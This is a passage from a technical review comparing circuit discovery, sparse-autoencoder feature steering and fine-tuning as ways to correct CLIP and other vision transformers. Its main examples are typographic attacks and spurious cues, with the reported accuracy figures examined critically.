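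ACDC and Vi-CD can handle redundancy because they test each edge on what remains of the graph. If two edges do the same job and either is enough, the search removes the first one it tests and then keeps the second. The drawback is that the choice between them is arbitrary, which is one reason repeated runs of Vi-CD find somewhat different circuits for the same class.

On a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. However, Żukowska and colleagues measured each circuit's accuracy only on images of its own class, so a zebra circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score 100%. Pruning on the zebra logit doesn't prevent this. Their best evidence against this possibility comes from CLIP, where they merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without further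 training, which two circuits with fixed outputs couldn't do.

They also measured how much pairs of circuits overlap, dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped most with those for other dogs, and the circuit for revolvers with those for rifles. This suggests that the model reuses connections for similar things. It is weaker evidence about how the model recognises them, because the labels of similar classes also have similar text embeddings, so circuits that only favoured those labels might overlap too.

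### Faster searches with gradients

Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of cutting all the edges at the same time, with two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts it, the cost no longer grows with the number of edges. The score of an edge from u to v is

score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L(v),

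where ∇L(v) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. An edge scores high if its sender's output differs a lot between the two images and the result is sensitive to the receiver's input.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the activation moves from its original value to its corrupted one. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the scores with the true effects of patching in a small language model. The scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to make an edge look about twice as important as it was.

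A gradient can also miss an important edge. Suppose a logit rises one-for-one with some activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 4 for the original image and 0 for the corrupted one, cutting the edge lowers the logit by 1. But the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. If the activation moves evenly between its two values, EAP-IG with five steps would measure the slope at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. Multiplying this average by the difference of 4 gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

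Żukowska and colleagues adapted EAP and EAP-IG to vision transformers. At similar accuracy, Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than those from EAP-IG, the better of the two. On the ImageNet classifier, EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps in EAP-IG made hardly any difference, so poor gradient estimates are probably not the main problem. More likely, the problem is that EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others stayed in place. When either of two edges is enough on its own, both can look unimportant, and a method that ranks edges by score may remove both. Hanna and colleagues warn that scoring edges independently, even by actual patching, may be less accurate than a search like ACDC.

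This seems to conflict with Syed and colleagues' finding that EAP beats ACDC on language models, but they measured how well each method recovered circuits people had found by hand. Żukowska and colleagues measured how well the model performs with only the circuit. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can score well on recovery and poorly on performance. Performance seems more relevant to steering, though neither measure tests what happens when someone intervenes on the circuit.

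### From a circuit to an edit

For typographic attacks, the two images in a pair switch roles. The attacked picture counts as the original, and the same picture without writing counts as the corrupted version. Pruning keeps the edges that the text's effect on the answer depends on.

Żukowska and colleagues worked with OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an openly available version of CLIP that cuts an image into 49 large patches. They tried 29 words and kept 13 that often fooled the model. Success varied widely by word. Writing "orange" along the border made the model answer "orange" for 83.2% of images, while "projectile" never worked in that position.

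Żukowska and colleagues use the circuit to choose where to steer, then apply directional ablation to remove a computed direction there. To compute the directions, they ran 160 pairs of images through the model and recorded the output of each component in the circuit. They scaled every activation to length one so that a few image pairs with large activations would not dominate the average. They then subtracted the text-free activation from the attacked one and averaged the differences. Each component has a separate direction for each of 50 positions, the 49 patches and the class token. Three other ways of scaling and combining the differences also worked, though less well.

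It isn't entirely clear which components this steering affects. The appendix describes changing the sender's output at places that correspond to edges of the circuit. Read literally, this means every later component would receive the altered output, whether or not the circuit includes its connection to the sender. The edges would then only help to choose which components to steer, and the method would lose its intended advantage over switching off heads. The appendix could also mean that only the components that the circuit's edges connect to the sender receive the altered output.

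### What it costs to stop the attack

Żukowska and colleagues tested three layouts: one large piece of text, many small ones, and text along the border of the image. They raised the steering strength until the attack success rate had fallen by 90%, then reported the results at that strength. The size of the fall is therefore largely a target they set, and the price in accuracy is the real finding:

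| Layout | Attack success rate | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images | Clean accuracy lost per point of attack success removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 0.03 |
| Small text | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 0.04 |
| Border text | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 0.20 |

The last column shows the loss on clean images divided by the fall in attack success. This is 1.2/36.3 ≈ 0.03 for large text and 7.2/36.4 ≈ 0.20 for border text, so each point of protection came with about six times as much loss in the border test. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that border text disrupts the image more. The loss in the border test also varied by word, from about 2 points for "orange" to about 11 for "mask".

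Whether steering is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how common attacks are. With the large-text figures, steering raises accuracy by 15.3 points on attacked images and lowers it by 1.2 points on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 7% of images carry an attack. With the border figures, more than about 40% would have to carry one. Few applications would see that many attacks, although someone who fears a deliberate attack more than an ordinary mistake might accept the loss anyway.

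Steering usually pushed the written word out of the model's top five answers, not just out of first place. For large text, the word was among the top five for 68.0% of attacked images before steering and 8.1% afterwards. Steering also recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 points of accuracy that the model had lost to the large text, so the model was not simply switching to other wrong answers.

The table's comparison between layouts, however, conflicts with other measurements by Żukowska and colleagues. In the table, the three attacks are almost equally effective before steering, at about 39%. But when the researchers measured each word separately in each layout on the unsteered model, the twelve words with individual steering results averaged 39% for large text, 61% for small text and 67% for border text. The simplest explanation is that all three tests used images with large text, and that only the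 images used to find the circuits and directions differed. If so, the second and third rows show that a defence built from one layout can work against another, which is encouraging, but they don't show that steering stops small text or border text, which are the stronger attacks on this model.

Żukowska and colleagues also seem to have built each defence knowing the attack word in advance. They find circuits for each attack word and report the results word by word, so the defence against "orange" appears to have been tested only on "orange", whereas a real attacker can choose any word. Hufe and colleagues, by contrast, searched for attention heads using many different words, then tested them on photographs with words that others had chosen.

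A defence built for one word might also damage the model's ability to recognise the object that word names. CLIP has neurons that respond both to an object and to its written name, so the direction for "orange" may include part of what the model uses to recognise real oranges. The accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this, because oranges are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and losing the class completely would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Testing the model on photographs of oranges, with and without steering, would be easy and would measure selectivity much better.

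### Steering random connections instead

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the steering on a random set of edges as large as the circuit, and on another of the same size that excluded the circuit's edges, as controls. They varied the steering strength and how deep into the model the steered edges could reach.

Steering random edges reduced attack success much less, and less consistently, than steering the circuit's edges. Steering only edges outside the circuit did not meaningfully reduce attack success unless the model's general performance also deteriorated badly. When the steered edges reached no further than the middle layers, strong steering outside the circuit made attacks more successful than they were against the unsteered model.

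As the strength rose, steering random edges damaged accuracy about as much as steering the circuit did, but it had less effect on the attack. Random edges can be too easy a control, since most edges in a large graph hardly matter and steering them may do nothing, but the loss of accuracy makes that less of a concern here. The controls show that it matters where one steers, and that general damage to the model doesn't explain the protection. They don't show that one needs a list of edges to find the right place, or that the same directions would do worse if applied to a whole layer. Żukowska and colleagues present these results only as plots, so one can't calculate the accuracy lost per point of protection for the random edges and compare it with the figures for the circuit.

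The second control hints that steering an edge changes only what the selected receiver gets, not the sender's whole output. A component can have edges both inside and outside the circuit. If steering an edge changed the sender's whole output, steering the outside edges would often change the same outputs as steering the circuit, and should also weaken the attack, but it mostly didn't. This evidence is indirect, since the circuit might depend on components with few edges outside it.

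Steering was already effective when Żukowska and colleagues limited it to edges that end in early layers. Hufe and colleagues found that the written word becomes readable only in the second half of the model, but they looked only at the class token, and Vi-CD also steers the patches. The model may well process the writing within the patches first and pass it to the class token later, which would reconcile the two results. The two methods would then interrupt the same process at different stages.

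### Guns in captions

The other steering test used altered captions instead of writing in the images. Park, Um and colleagues (2023) tested models that match pictures with captions in *RoCOCO*. They took captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and replaced one noun in each, choosing a noun whose removal hardly affected the caption's embedding. In the "Danger" version, the new word suggests a threat, so a woman holding a red umbrella might become a woman holding a red gun. The model must find the right caption for each picture among 25,000 original captions and 25,000 altered ones.

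Żukowska and colleagues steered the image network along the circuits it uses to recognise an assault rifle, a revolver and a rifle. Their idea was that the embedding of a harmless picture can contain traces of weapon-related concepts, which raise its similarity to a caption about a gun. At a strength of 0.4, the results were:

| Circuit | Altered captions retrieved, steering the circuit | Altered captions retrieved, steering random edges | Correct caption ranked first, steering the circuit | Correct caption ranked first, steering random edges |
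|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% | 42.36% | 41.69% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% | 42.01% | 41.49% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% | 43.47% | 41.95% |

Without steering, the model retrieved altered captions at a rate of 11.68% and ranked a correct caption first for 40.42% of the images. Park and colleagues had measured a rate of 19.69% for altered captions with the original CLIP of the same size, but the two rates aren't comparable. Park and colleagues counted only altered captions that came first, whereas Żukowska and colleagues describe counting them over the top few results, and the two models were trained differently.

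Steering random edges produced about 40% of the reduction that steering the circuits did. For the assault rifle, for example, steering the circuit lowered the rate by 6.5 points and steering random edges lowered it by 2.6. The gap of about 4 points is large compared with the variation between random seeds, so selecting the circuit's edges does help, but by less than the fall from 11.68% to about 5% suggests. The three rows are also less independent than they look, because the circuits for these weapons share many of their edges.

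A strength of 0.3 arguably gave a better balance. The rifle circuit lowered the rate to 5.59%, nearly as far as at 0.4, and the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct rose to 44.33%. So the user can trade some protection for accuracy in small steps.

Żukowska and colleagues didn't steer along the circuit of an unrelated object, such as a fish, so it's hard to know whether the benefit comes from suppressing evidence for weapons or from weakening any set of edges that the model uses to recognise objects. They also don't report what happens when the picture does show a gun. The intervention suppresses the model's evidence for weapons, so it might make real ones harder to detect, and a company that wanted to screen images for weapons would need to know whether it does before using it.

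Żukowska and colleagues didn't compare Vi-CD with another defence in either test, although they cite Dyslexify and could have run it on the same attacked images. The later comparison by Liu and colleagues includes Dyslexify and a trained defence called Defense-Prefix, but not Vi-CD.

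## The case for directions and sparse features without a circuit

Żukowska and colleagues steered CLIP by removing a direction along selected connections. On another view, the direction is enough, because one can change a behaviour by turning some quantity in the model's representation up or down, regardless of how the model computes it.

The best argument for this view is that attention heads add their outputs together in the residual stream. Suppose twenty heads each add a little information about a written word to the class token. Switching off the heads requires finding all twenty, and if the search misses a few, information about the word may still reach the class token, as may have happened to Hufe and colleagues with ViT-bigG. But if the twenty heads write along a common direction, removing that direction from the sum after the last of them has written removes all their contributions,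 including those of heads that nobody has identified.

Directions and sparse features can also be reused. Each new behaviour needs a new circuit search, whereas a single dictionary of features can be used for any problem whose concepts it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), for example, a vision transformer looking at a blue jay has an active feature that responds to blue feathers. Suppressing that feature makes the model answer "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. This works without identifying which attention heads detect feathers.

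All this assumes that a concept has its own direction, which researchers can find and remove without removing much else. Researchers mainly try to find such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, most of them zero. The decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation:

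x = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + b + ε

Each n is a fixed direction of length one, b is a constant vector, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation f. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a CLIP model with 768-dimensional activations. Their SAEs have 49,152 features each, or 64 per dimension.

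Training requires only activations, without labels. It adjusts both parts to minimise

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where λ sets how strongly to penalise large or numerous feature activations. Take a toy dictionary with n₁ = (1, 0), n₂ = (0, 1) and n₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let b be zero. The activation (3, 4) equals 3n₁ + 4n₂, with a penalty of 7λ, but it also equals 5n₃, with a penalty of only 5λ. Training therefore favours the description with one feature. Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest features for each activation.

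To work out what a feature stands for, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most. To steer with it, they change its activation and add the difference to the original vector:

x′ = x + (new value − old value) × n.

A new value of zero suppresses the feature, and a value above the old one amplifies it.

This can be more precise than directional ablation. In the toy dictionary, the activation (5, 4) is 5n₃ + 2n₁. Suppressing the third feature leaves (2, 0), the contribution of the first. Directional ablation along n₃ removes the activation's whole component in that direction, which is 6.2n₃ because n₁ also points partly that way. This leaves (1.28, −0.96), so the first feature is damaged too. But the SAE has this advantage only if its dictionary contains the concepts the model uses, and training it to reconstruct activations doesn't guarantee that.

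### How many features move the answer

Joseph and colleagues measured how many CLIP features work as handles. They set one feature to a fixed value on every patch, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting image embedding with the text embeddings of 5,000 words. A feature's steerability is

S = Σ (probability after steering − probability before)²,

summed over the words and averaged over images. (Their printed formula omits the sum over words, but their worked example includes it.) If the probability starts out thinly spread and steering moves it evenly onto n words, the score is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. One word gives 1, two give 0.5 and ten give 0.1. Joseph and colleagues count a feature as steerable if it scores above 0.10, so it has to concentrate the probability on roughly ten words or fewer.

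In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed. About 100 of them moved essentially all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". A sampled quarter of the features could steer the model to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with only about 50 for a sampled quarter of the neurons.

That comparison overstates the features' advantage. A quarter of the dictionary is about 12,000 features, while a quarter of the 768 neurons is 192, so there was one reachable word for every 22 features and one for every 4 neurons. Joseph and colleagues report that similar shares of features and neurons are steerable. The SAE offers more steerable units mainly because it has so many more units overall, which is still useful to someone who needs to steer a particular concept.

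It is also easy to steer CLIP's final image embedding toward many words. Adding a large enough multiple of the text embedding of "dragon" will make "dragon" the best match for any picture, and the same works for every word in the vocabulary. Selectivity is harder to achieve, and steerability only partly measures it. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally could score as well as one promoting two related words. They also measured steerability at an activation of 150, because higher values had no further effect. This tests how far a feature can push the model, but most corrections require suppressing something.

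### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues tested suppression on two datasets with misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model has to classify gender without relying on whether the person is blond. In Waterbirds, it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where researchers have pasted the birds onto water or land backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst.

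For each layer, they selected the features with a higher average activation on images with the cue than on images without it, and set those features to zero. This is the difference of means again, taken feature by feature. They used validation images to decide how large the difference had to be. Under the strict rule, they looked for gains in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the relaxed rule, other groups could lose up to 4% in accuracy. As controls, they applied the same selection to the model's own neurons and also suppressed random features:

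| Dataset and rule | Worst group, unsteered | Selected SAE features | Selected neurons | Random SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 81.11% | 78.89% | 77.78% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 86.67% | 80.56% | 78.89% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 24.61% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 36.60% | 22.43% | 22.59% |

Each figure is the best result from any layer and, in the two SAE columns, from any of several SAEs. Picking the best result inflates the figures, but those for random features were picked from just as many results and show almost no gain. The neuron figures were picked from fewer results, one per layer.

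The gains under the strict rule are small in absolute terms. The CelebA accuracies move in steps of 1/180, so the worst group apparently contained 180 portraits, and the rise to 81.11% means six more correct answers. The gain under the relaxed rule was sixteen. The CelebA result is more convincing for its consistency than its size, because selected features helped in every layer, while random ones never raised worst-group accuracy under the strict rule.

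On Waterbirds, the gain is small largely because of the strict rule. In six of the twelve layers, the results match the unsteered model's exactly, so the search apparently found nothing worth suppressing. Backgrounds can mislead CLIP, but they also help it. A water background makes a waterbird easier to recognise, so removing background features tends to lower accuracy in other groups. Allowing that loss raised the gain from 2 points to 14. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that backgrounds are more diffuse than hair colour and mix with other features early on. Their best Waterbirds results came from layers 2 and 5, compared with layers 7 to 9 for CelebA.

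Even the relaxed result is poor, since guessing between two answers would score 50%. CLIP gets most of these birds wrong, and the labels may be part of the reason, since the text embedding of "waterbird" probably matches pictures of water. Suppressing features in the image network can't fix that. The paper's main table also makes the strict result look better than it was. For layer 2, it lists 71.95% overall accuracy beside 24.61% for the worst group, but the two numbers come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

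### Steering without labels

Joseph and colleagues had to know which cue was misleading the model. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), a method meant to work without that knowledge. VS2 trains an SAE on the final class tokens of unlabelled images. For a new image, it multiplies all active features by a factor γ, decodes the result, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. It then adds λ times this difference to the class token and rescales the token to its original length.

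A little algebra shows what this does. The difference between the two reconstructions is (γ − 1) times the sum of the active features, and that sum equals x − b − ε. With α = λ(γ − 1), the steered activation before rescaling is

x + α(x − b) − αε.

The constant b is close to the average activation of the training images. VS2 therefore pushes each image away from the average image, with an error that depends on how badly the SAE rebuilds it.

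If the SAE were perfect, ε would be zero, the individual features would drop out of the formula, and the same step would need only the average activation. Ignoring normalisation, the score of a label with text embedding t changes from x·t to (1 + α)(x·t) − α(b·t), so labels that resemble the average image lose the most. That would help if CLIP assigns some labels too readily. The paper's main comparisons don't include the obvious control, which is to push images away from a plain average without an SAE.

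VS2 improved accuracy on all nine datasets Chatzoudis and colleagues tried when its SAE was trained on each dataset's own unlabelled images. With the smaller-patch version of CLIP (ViT-B/16), the gains were 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 (small everyday images), 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.1 on CUB-200 (bird species). VS2 adds less than 0.1% to the computation for each image. Methods that tune the text prompt for each image reached about 62 to 63% on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, compared with 58.1% for VS2, but they have to run gradient descent at test time.

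VS2 is less reliable when the SAE is trained on other data. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together and used it on all nine datasets with ViT-B/32. Accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.6% on aircraft models and from 51.8% to 45.8% on SUN, a collection of scenes. It also fell by 3 points on CUB-200, despite that dataset being in the SAE's training data. CUB-200 is much smaller than the other two training sets, so the SAE probably learned little about telling birds apart.

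Chatzoudis and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy better feature selection could add. For each test image, they used another vision model to retrieve 50 similar training images and computed a direction from the SAE features that separate neighbours of the right class from the rest. When they used the neighbours' true labels, ViT-B/32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.1% to 82.0%. They describe the difference between this result and ordinary VS2 as a gap between what matters for reconstruction and what matters for the task.

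But a plain difference of means between the same two groups of neighbours, with no SAE, reached 81.9%. The plain version was 7 points better than the sparse one on Tiny-ImageNet and 2.4 points worse on CUB-200. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the retrieved neighbours and their labels. When CLIP predicted the neighbours' labels on CUB-200, however, the sparse version raised accuracy by about a point, while the plain difference lowered it by nearly four.

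### Joining features into circuits

Some researchers use features as the parts of a circuit. *Interpreting Vision Transformers via Residual Replacement Model* analyses 6,600 SAE features across all layers of vision transformers and connects them into simplified circuits. In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine such circuits with steering in a toolbox called ViSAE.

ViSAE trains its SAEs on about 64,000 images chosen to cover 16,000 visual concepts, from colours and edges to objects and actions. It names each feature by matching the images that activate it to a concept in CLIP's embedding space. To trace a circuit, it sets one concept's activation to zero, decodes the changed set of concept activations into a model activation, runs the next transformer block, and encodes the output with that layer's SAE. The first concept influences the concepts that lose activation.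 For example, ViSAE might connect "vehicle" in one layer to "bus" in the next.

In one example, CLIP misclassified an image of a waterbird on land as a landbird, with 54% confidence. The most active concepts were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. When Li and colleagues set "tree" and "rock" to zero, CLIP classified the image as a waterbird with 89% confidence. When they raised both to 5, it classified the image as a landbird with 94% confidence. The changes in both directions are good evidence that these features affect the classification of this image. But they could have picked "tree" and "rock" from the list of active concepts without tracing any connections, so the example supports feature steering more than circuits.

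The abstract of *Inside the Visual Mind* reports that concept editing improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%, beating existing methods by 23.8%. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. From a starting accuracy of 48%, for example, a gain of 48.2 percentage points would give about 96%, while a relative gain of 48.2% would give about 71%.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), three members of the same group, later ran a more detailed comparison in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, replacing the SAE with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder breaks activations into sparse features, but it learns to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks in the same and later layers. Its weights therefore describe how features in one layer feed into later ones.

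They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's final representation and traced one circuit for images with water backgrounds and another for images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify the bird, and that features in only one carry the background. They then fixed the background features at their average values:

| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
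|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Standard SAE | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK SAE, a newer variant | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE, removing land-related words by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

SpLiCE rewrites CLIP's final embedding as a combination of words, so it can only intervene at the end of the model. The random control removed highly active features, which pushed the model towards "landbird" for every image, so the gain in the transcoder row depends on choosing the right active features.

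Chen and colleagues used the same selection procedure for the two SAEs as for the transcoder, so the difference between 56% and 71% in the table mostly reflects the kind of feature rather than the use of a circuit. To isolate the circuit's contribution, they would have to select transcoder features in a simpler way, such as by the difference of means that Joseph and colleagues used, and compare the results. They also report only two of the four combinations of bird and background. Since they removed water features too, waterbirds on water may have become harder to recognise.

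### Debugging CLIP by hand

People can use features without tracing a circuit, a practical advantage that accuracy tables don't capture. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a web tool for steering CLIP's features. Only one of them had steered a model before.

The tool ranks the features of an image by their estimated effect on the answer, calculated as activation times gradient, and shows example images for each. A slider multiplies a feature's activation by a factor from 0 to 2. Participants worked on two kinds of error. In one, writing in the picture determined the answer instead of the object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job to a lower-status one. Participants first saw only the ranking and the examples, and later got the sliders.

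All eight corrected both errors, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Seven did so by suppressing suspicious features, and two by amplifying features for the right answer. One did both, cutting "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raising "banana" to 80%. Amplifying the right answer is a weaker test of an explanation, because it can work whatever caused the mistake, and it requires already knowing the answer.

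One participant fixed the text error on the fourth attempt without noticing that text was the problem or identifying the responsible feature. This supports the view that control doesn't require understanding, at least for a single image.

Before they had the sliders, two participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because the explanations looked plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Three still wanted outside validation, such as results on a full test set. Three worried that changing one feature might affect others, and one suggested displaying a global score beside each change so that users could see whether a local fix worsened performance elsewhere. Only one participant understood what the slider did, and several thought it changed the model's weights.

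Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the errors were easy to spot and that everyone succeeded. They also note that participants always used the sliders second, so practice may explain part of the change in how they reasoned. Participants corrected individual images, and the study did not measure how their edits would affect other images.

### Inactive handles, reconstruction errors and side effects

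Joseph and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the features they sampled fell below the steerability threshold. They suggest that such a feature may have no effect on the output, may work only together with others, or may have no matching word in the vocabulary. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which suggests a clear meaning that no single word captures. A defender of feature steering can reply that a user needs only the few features relevant to the problem, but the difficulty is then finding them.

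In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often choose the wrong units because they assume that the most active ones matter most. MICLIP learns a linear map from a model's activations into CLIP's embedding space, using both the input images and the labels the model predicts for them. Researchers can then compare any neuron or feature directly with a concept's text embedding. For each ImageNet class, they selected the five closest units and either doubled their activations or removed them. In CLIP, doubling the five features raised accuracy by 5.9 points and removing them lowered it by 17.7. With five neurons, the changes were only +1.1 and −1.5 points.

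In contrast, the neurons with the largest activations were important but not useful for control. Removing them from CLIP lowered its score by 23.3 points, but doubling them also lowered it by 8.1. These experiments test whether MICLIP finds the right units, but they don't provide a way to improve a classifier, because one has to know the correct class to decide which features to double. MICLIP's advantage over older methods was also small on texture classes that weren't in its training data, where doubling features gained 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method based on activations.

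Reconstruction error is a more general problem. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the final class token with its SAE reconstruction, without steering anything, ViT-B/32's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. The usual remedy is to keep the original activation and add only the intended change, as in the steering formula above. This keeps information that the SAE can't reconstruct, but the SAE then can't suppress any part of a concept that lies in ε.

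The error can at least warn users when not to steer. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = ‖ε‖² / ‖x − μ‖²,

where μ is the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than the average would. For the shared SAE on ViT-B/32, it was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 1.93 on CUB-200, where steering did harm. Skipping images with a high value brought accuracy on birds, aircraft and scenes back to about the unsteered level, mostly by steering almost none of them. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the check was less successful. At its strictest setting it still steered 54% of the images, and accuracy was 1.2 points below that of unsteered CLIP. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features matter for the task.

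A concept may also be spread over many features. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features per image patch in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. Their defence against typographic attacks had to suppress 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Suppressing a whole group is still possible, but it is harder to check what each feature represents and what else it affects.

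Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, consider ordinary SAE features too ambiguous for causal experiments, so they add supervision during training to tie part of the representation to concepts with known meanings. This should make it clearer what an intervention changes, but only for concepts chosen in advance, which loses some of the benefit of discovering features without labels.

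An SAE may not find better units than the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that, in vision, which units are better depends on the model. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, removing five neurons per class had almost no effect, while removing five features caused a 32-point drop. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, neurons were the better units to intervene on, with a 17-point drop from removing five neurons and an 11-point drop from removing five features.

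## The case for training and for editing weights

Controlling a model through circuits or features requires choosing a unit to work with, and the best choice seems to differ from model to model. Training avoids this choice. To make a model ignore misleading words in pictures, one can show it pictures that contain them, score its answers, and let gradient descent find the changes that raise the score. On this view, interpretability is worth the trouble only where it makes training less compute-intensive or safer, for example by narrowing down which weights to update, as Zhang and colleagues describe for language models.

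The best argument for training is that it can add an ability, whereas switching off a head or feature can only remove one. CLIP is poor at counting objects. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, trained it on pictures with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects. Its accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects then rose from 59% to over 99%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. It's hard to see which head or feature one could switch off to get that result.

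### The first defences against misleading text

Between 2022 and 2023, three groups trained defences against typographic attacks, each changing a different part of CLIP.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix W that maps its image and text embeddings from 512 numbers to 256. Each training example combines an ImageNet photograph and its label with a random string, a picture of that string, and a copy of the photograph with the string written on it. Half of the strings are nonsense. Training pulls the photograph with writing towards the clean photograph and the label, and pushes it away from the string. It also penalises ‖I − WWᵀ‖, which is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular and of length one. A W that meets this condition discards dimensions without distorting the ones it keeps. Without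 the penalty, ImageNet accuracy was 12.9% instead of 50.4%.

The projection removes almost all of CLIP's reading ability. Given a picture of a word and 20,258 candidates, CLIP picked the right word 76.3% of the time before the projection and 1.4% afterwards. But ImageNet accuracy fell by more than six points, from 56.7%. Since W is linear, this method is related to the direction methods, and it uses training to choose which half of the space to discard.

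Ilharco and colleagues' method, PAINT, changes the image network itself. They pasted wrong class names onto photographs of scenes, fine-tuned CLIP to give the right answers, and then averaged the old and new weights:

θ(patched) = (1 − α)·θ(original) + α·θ(fine-tuned).

With α = 0.35, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 2 to 3 ends up at 2.35. The researchers choose α using held-out images from both the new task and an old one. The averaged network worked well here, though this isn't guaranteed for two good networks because neural networks are nonlinear. In the largest model, accuracy on 110 photographs of real attacks rose by 41 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. Averaging worked less well for small models and for many patches in a row, where the losses on earlier tasks can add up.

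Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed only the labels. They learned the vector of a single made-up word and put it in front of every class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [new word] dog". The training loss is

L = L(defence) + 3·L(identity).

The defence term penalises wrong answers on attacked images. The identity term penalises any change the new word makes to the label probabilities on clean images. Adding the identity term raised average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 55.4% to 60.9%, close to the original model's 61.6%. On the same datasets, Azuma and Matsui measured 59.6% for their version of PAINT and 49.5% for the learned projection.

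Because the prefix leaves the image network unchanged, they could add it to an object detector built on CLIP without further training. On attacked images, a standard detection score rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when the detector received the correct boxes, but only from 11.0 to 14.4 when it proposed its own. The image embedding still contains the written word, so the prefix can't help a system that uses the embedding without comparing it to class names.

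Researchers now use these defences mostly as baselines. Since 2025, work on the problem has moved towards interventions that leave the weights alone, such as Hufe and colleagues' head ablation, Joseph and colleagues' feature suppression, and Liu and colleagues' label-free method. Hufe and colleagues also retrained Defense-Prefix on a larger CLIP model, using attacked ImageNet-100 images. With the retrained prefix, accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images rose by 1.9 points, but accuracy on aircraft fell by 3.4, twice the loss from Dyslexify. They suspect that the prefix had partly learned to classify ImageNet-100. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the prefix lost less accuracy than Dyslexify on pictures of food (0.7 points against 1.2).

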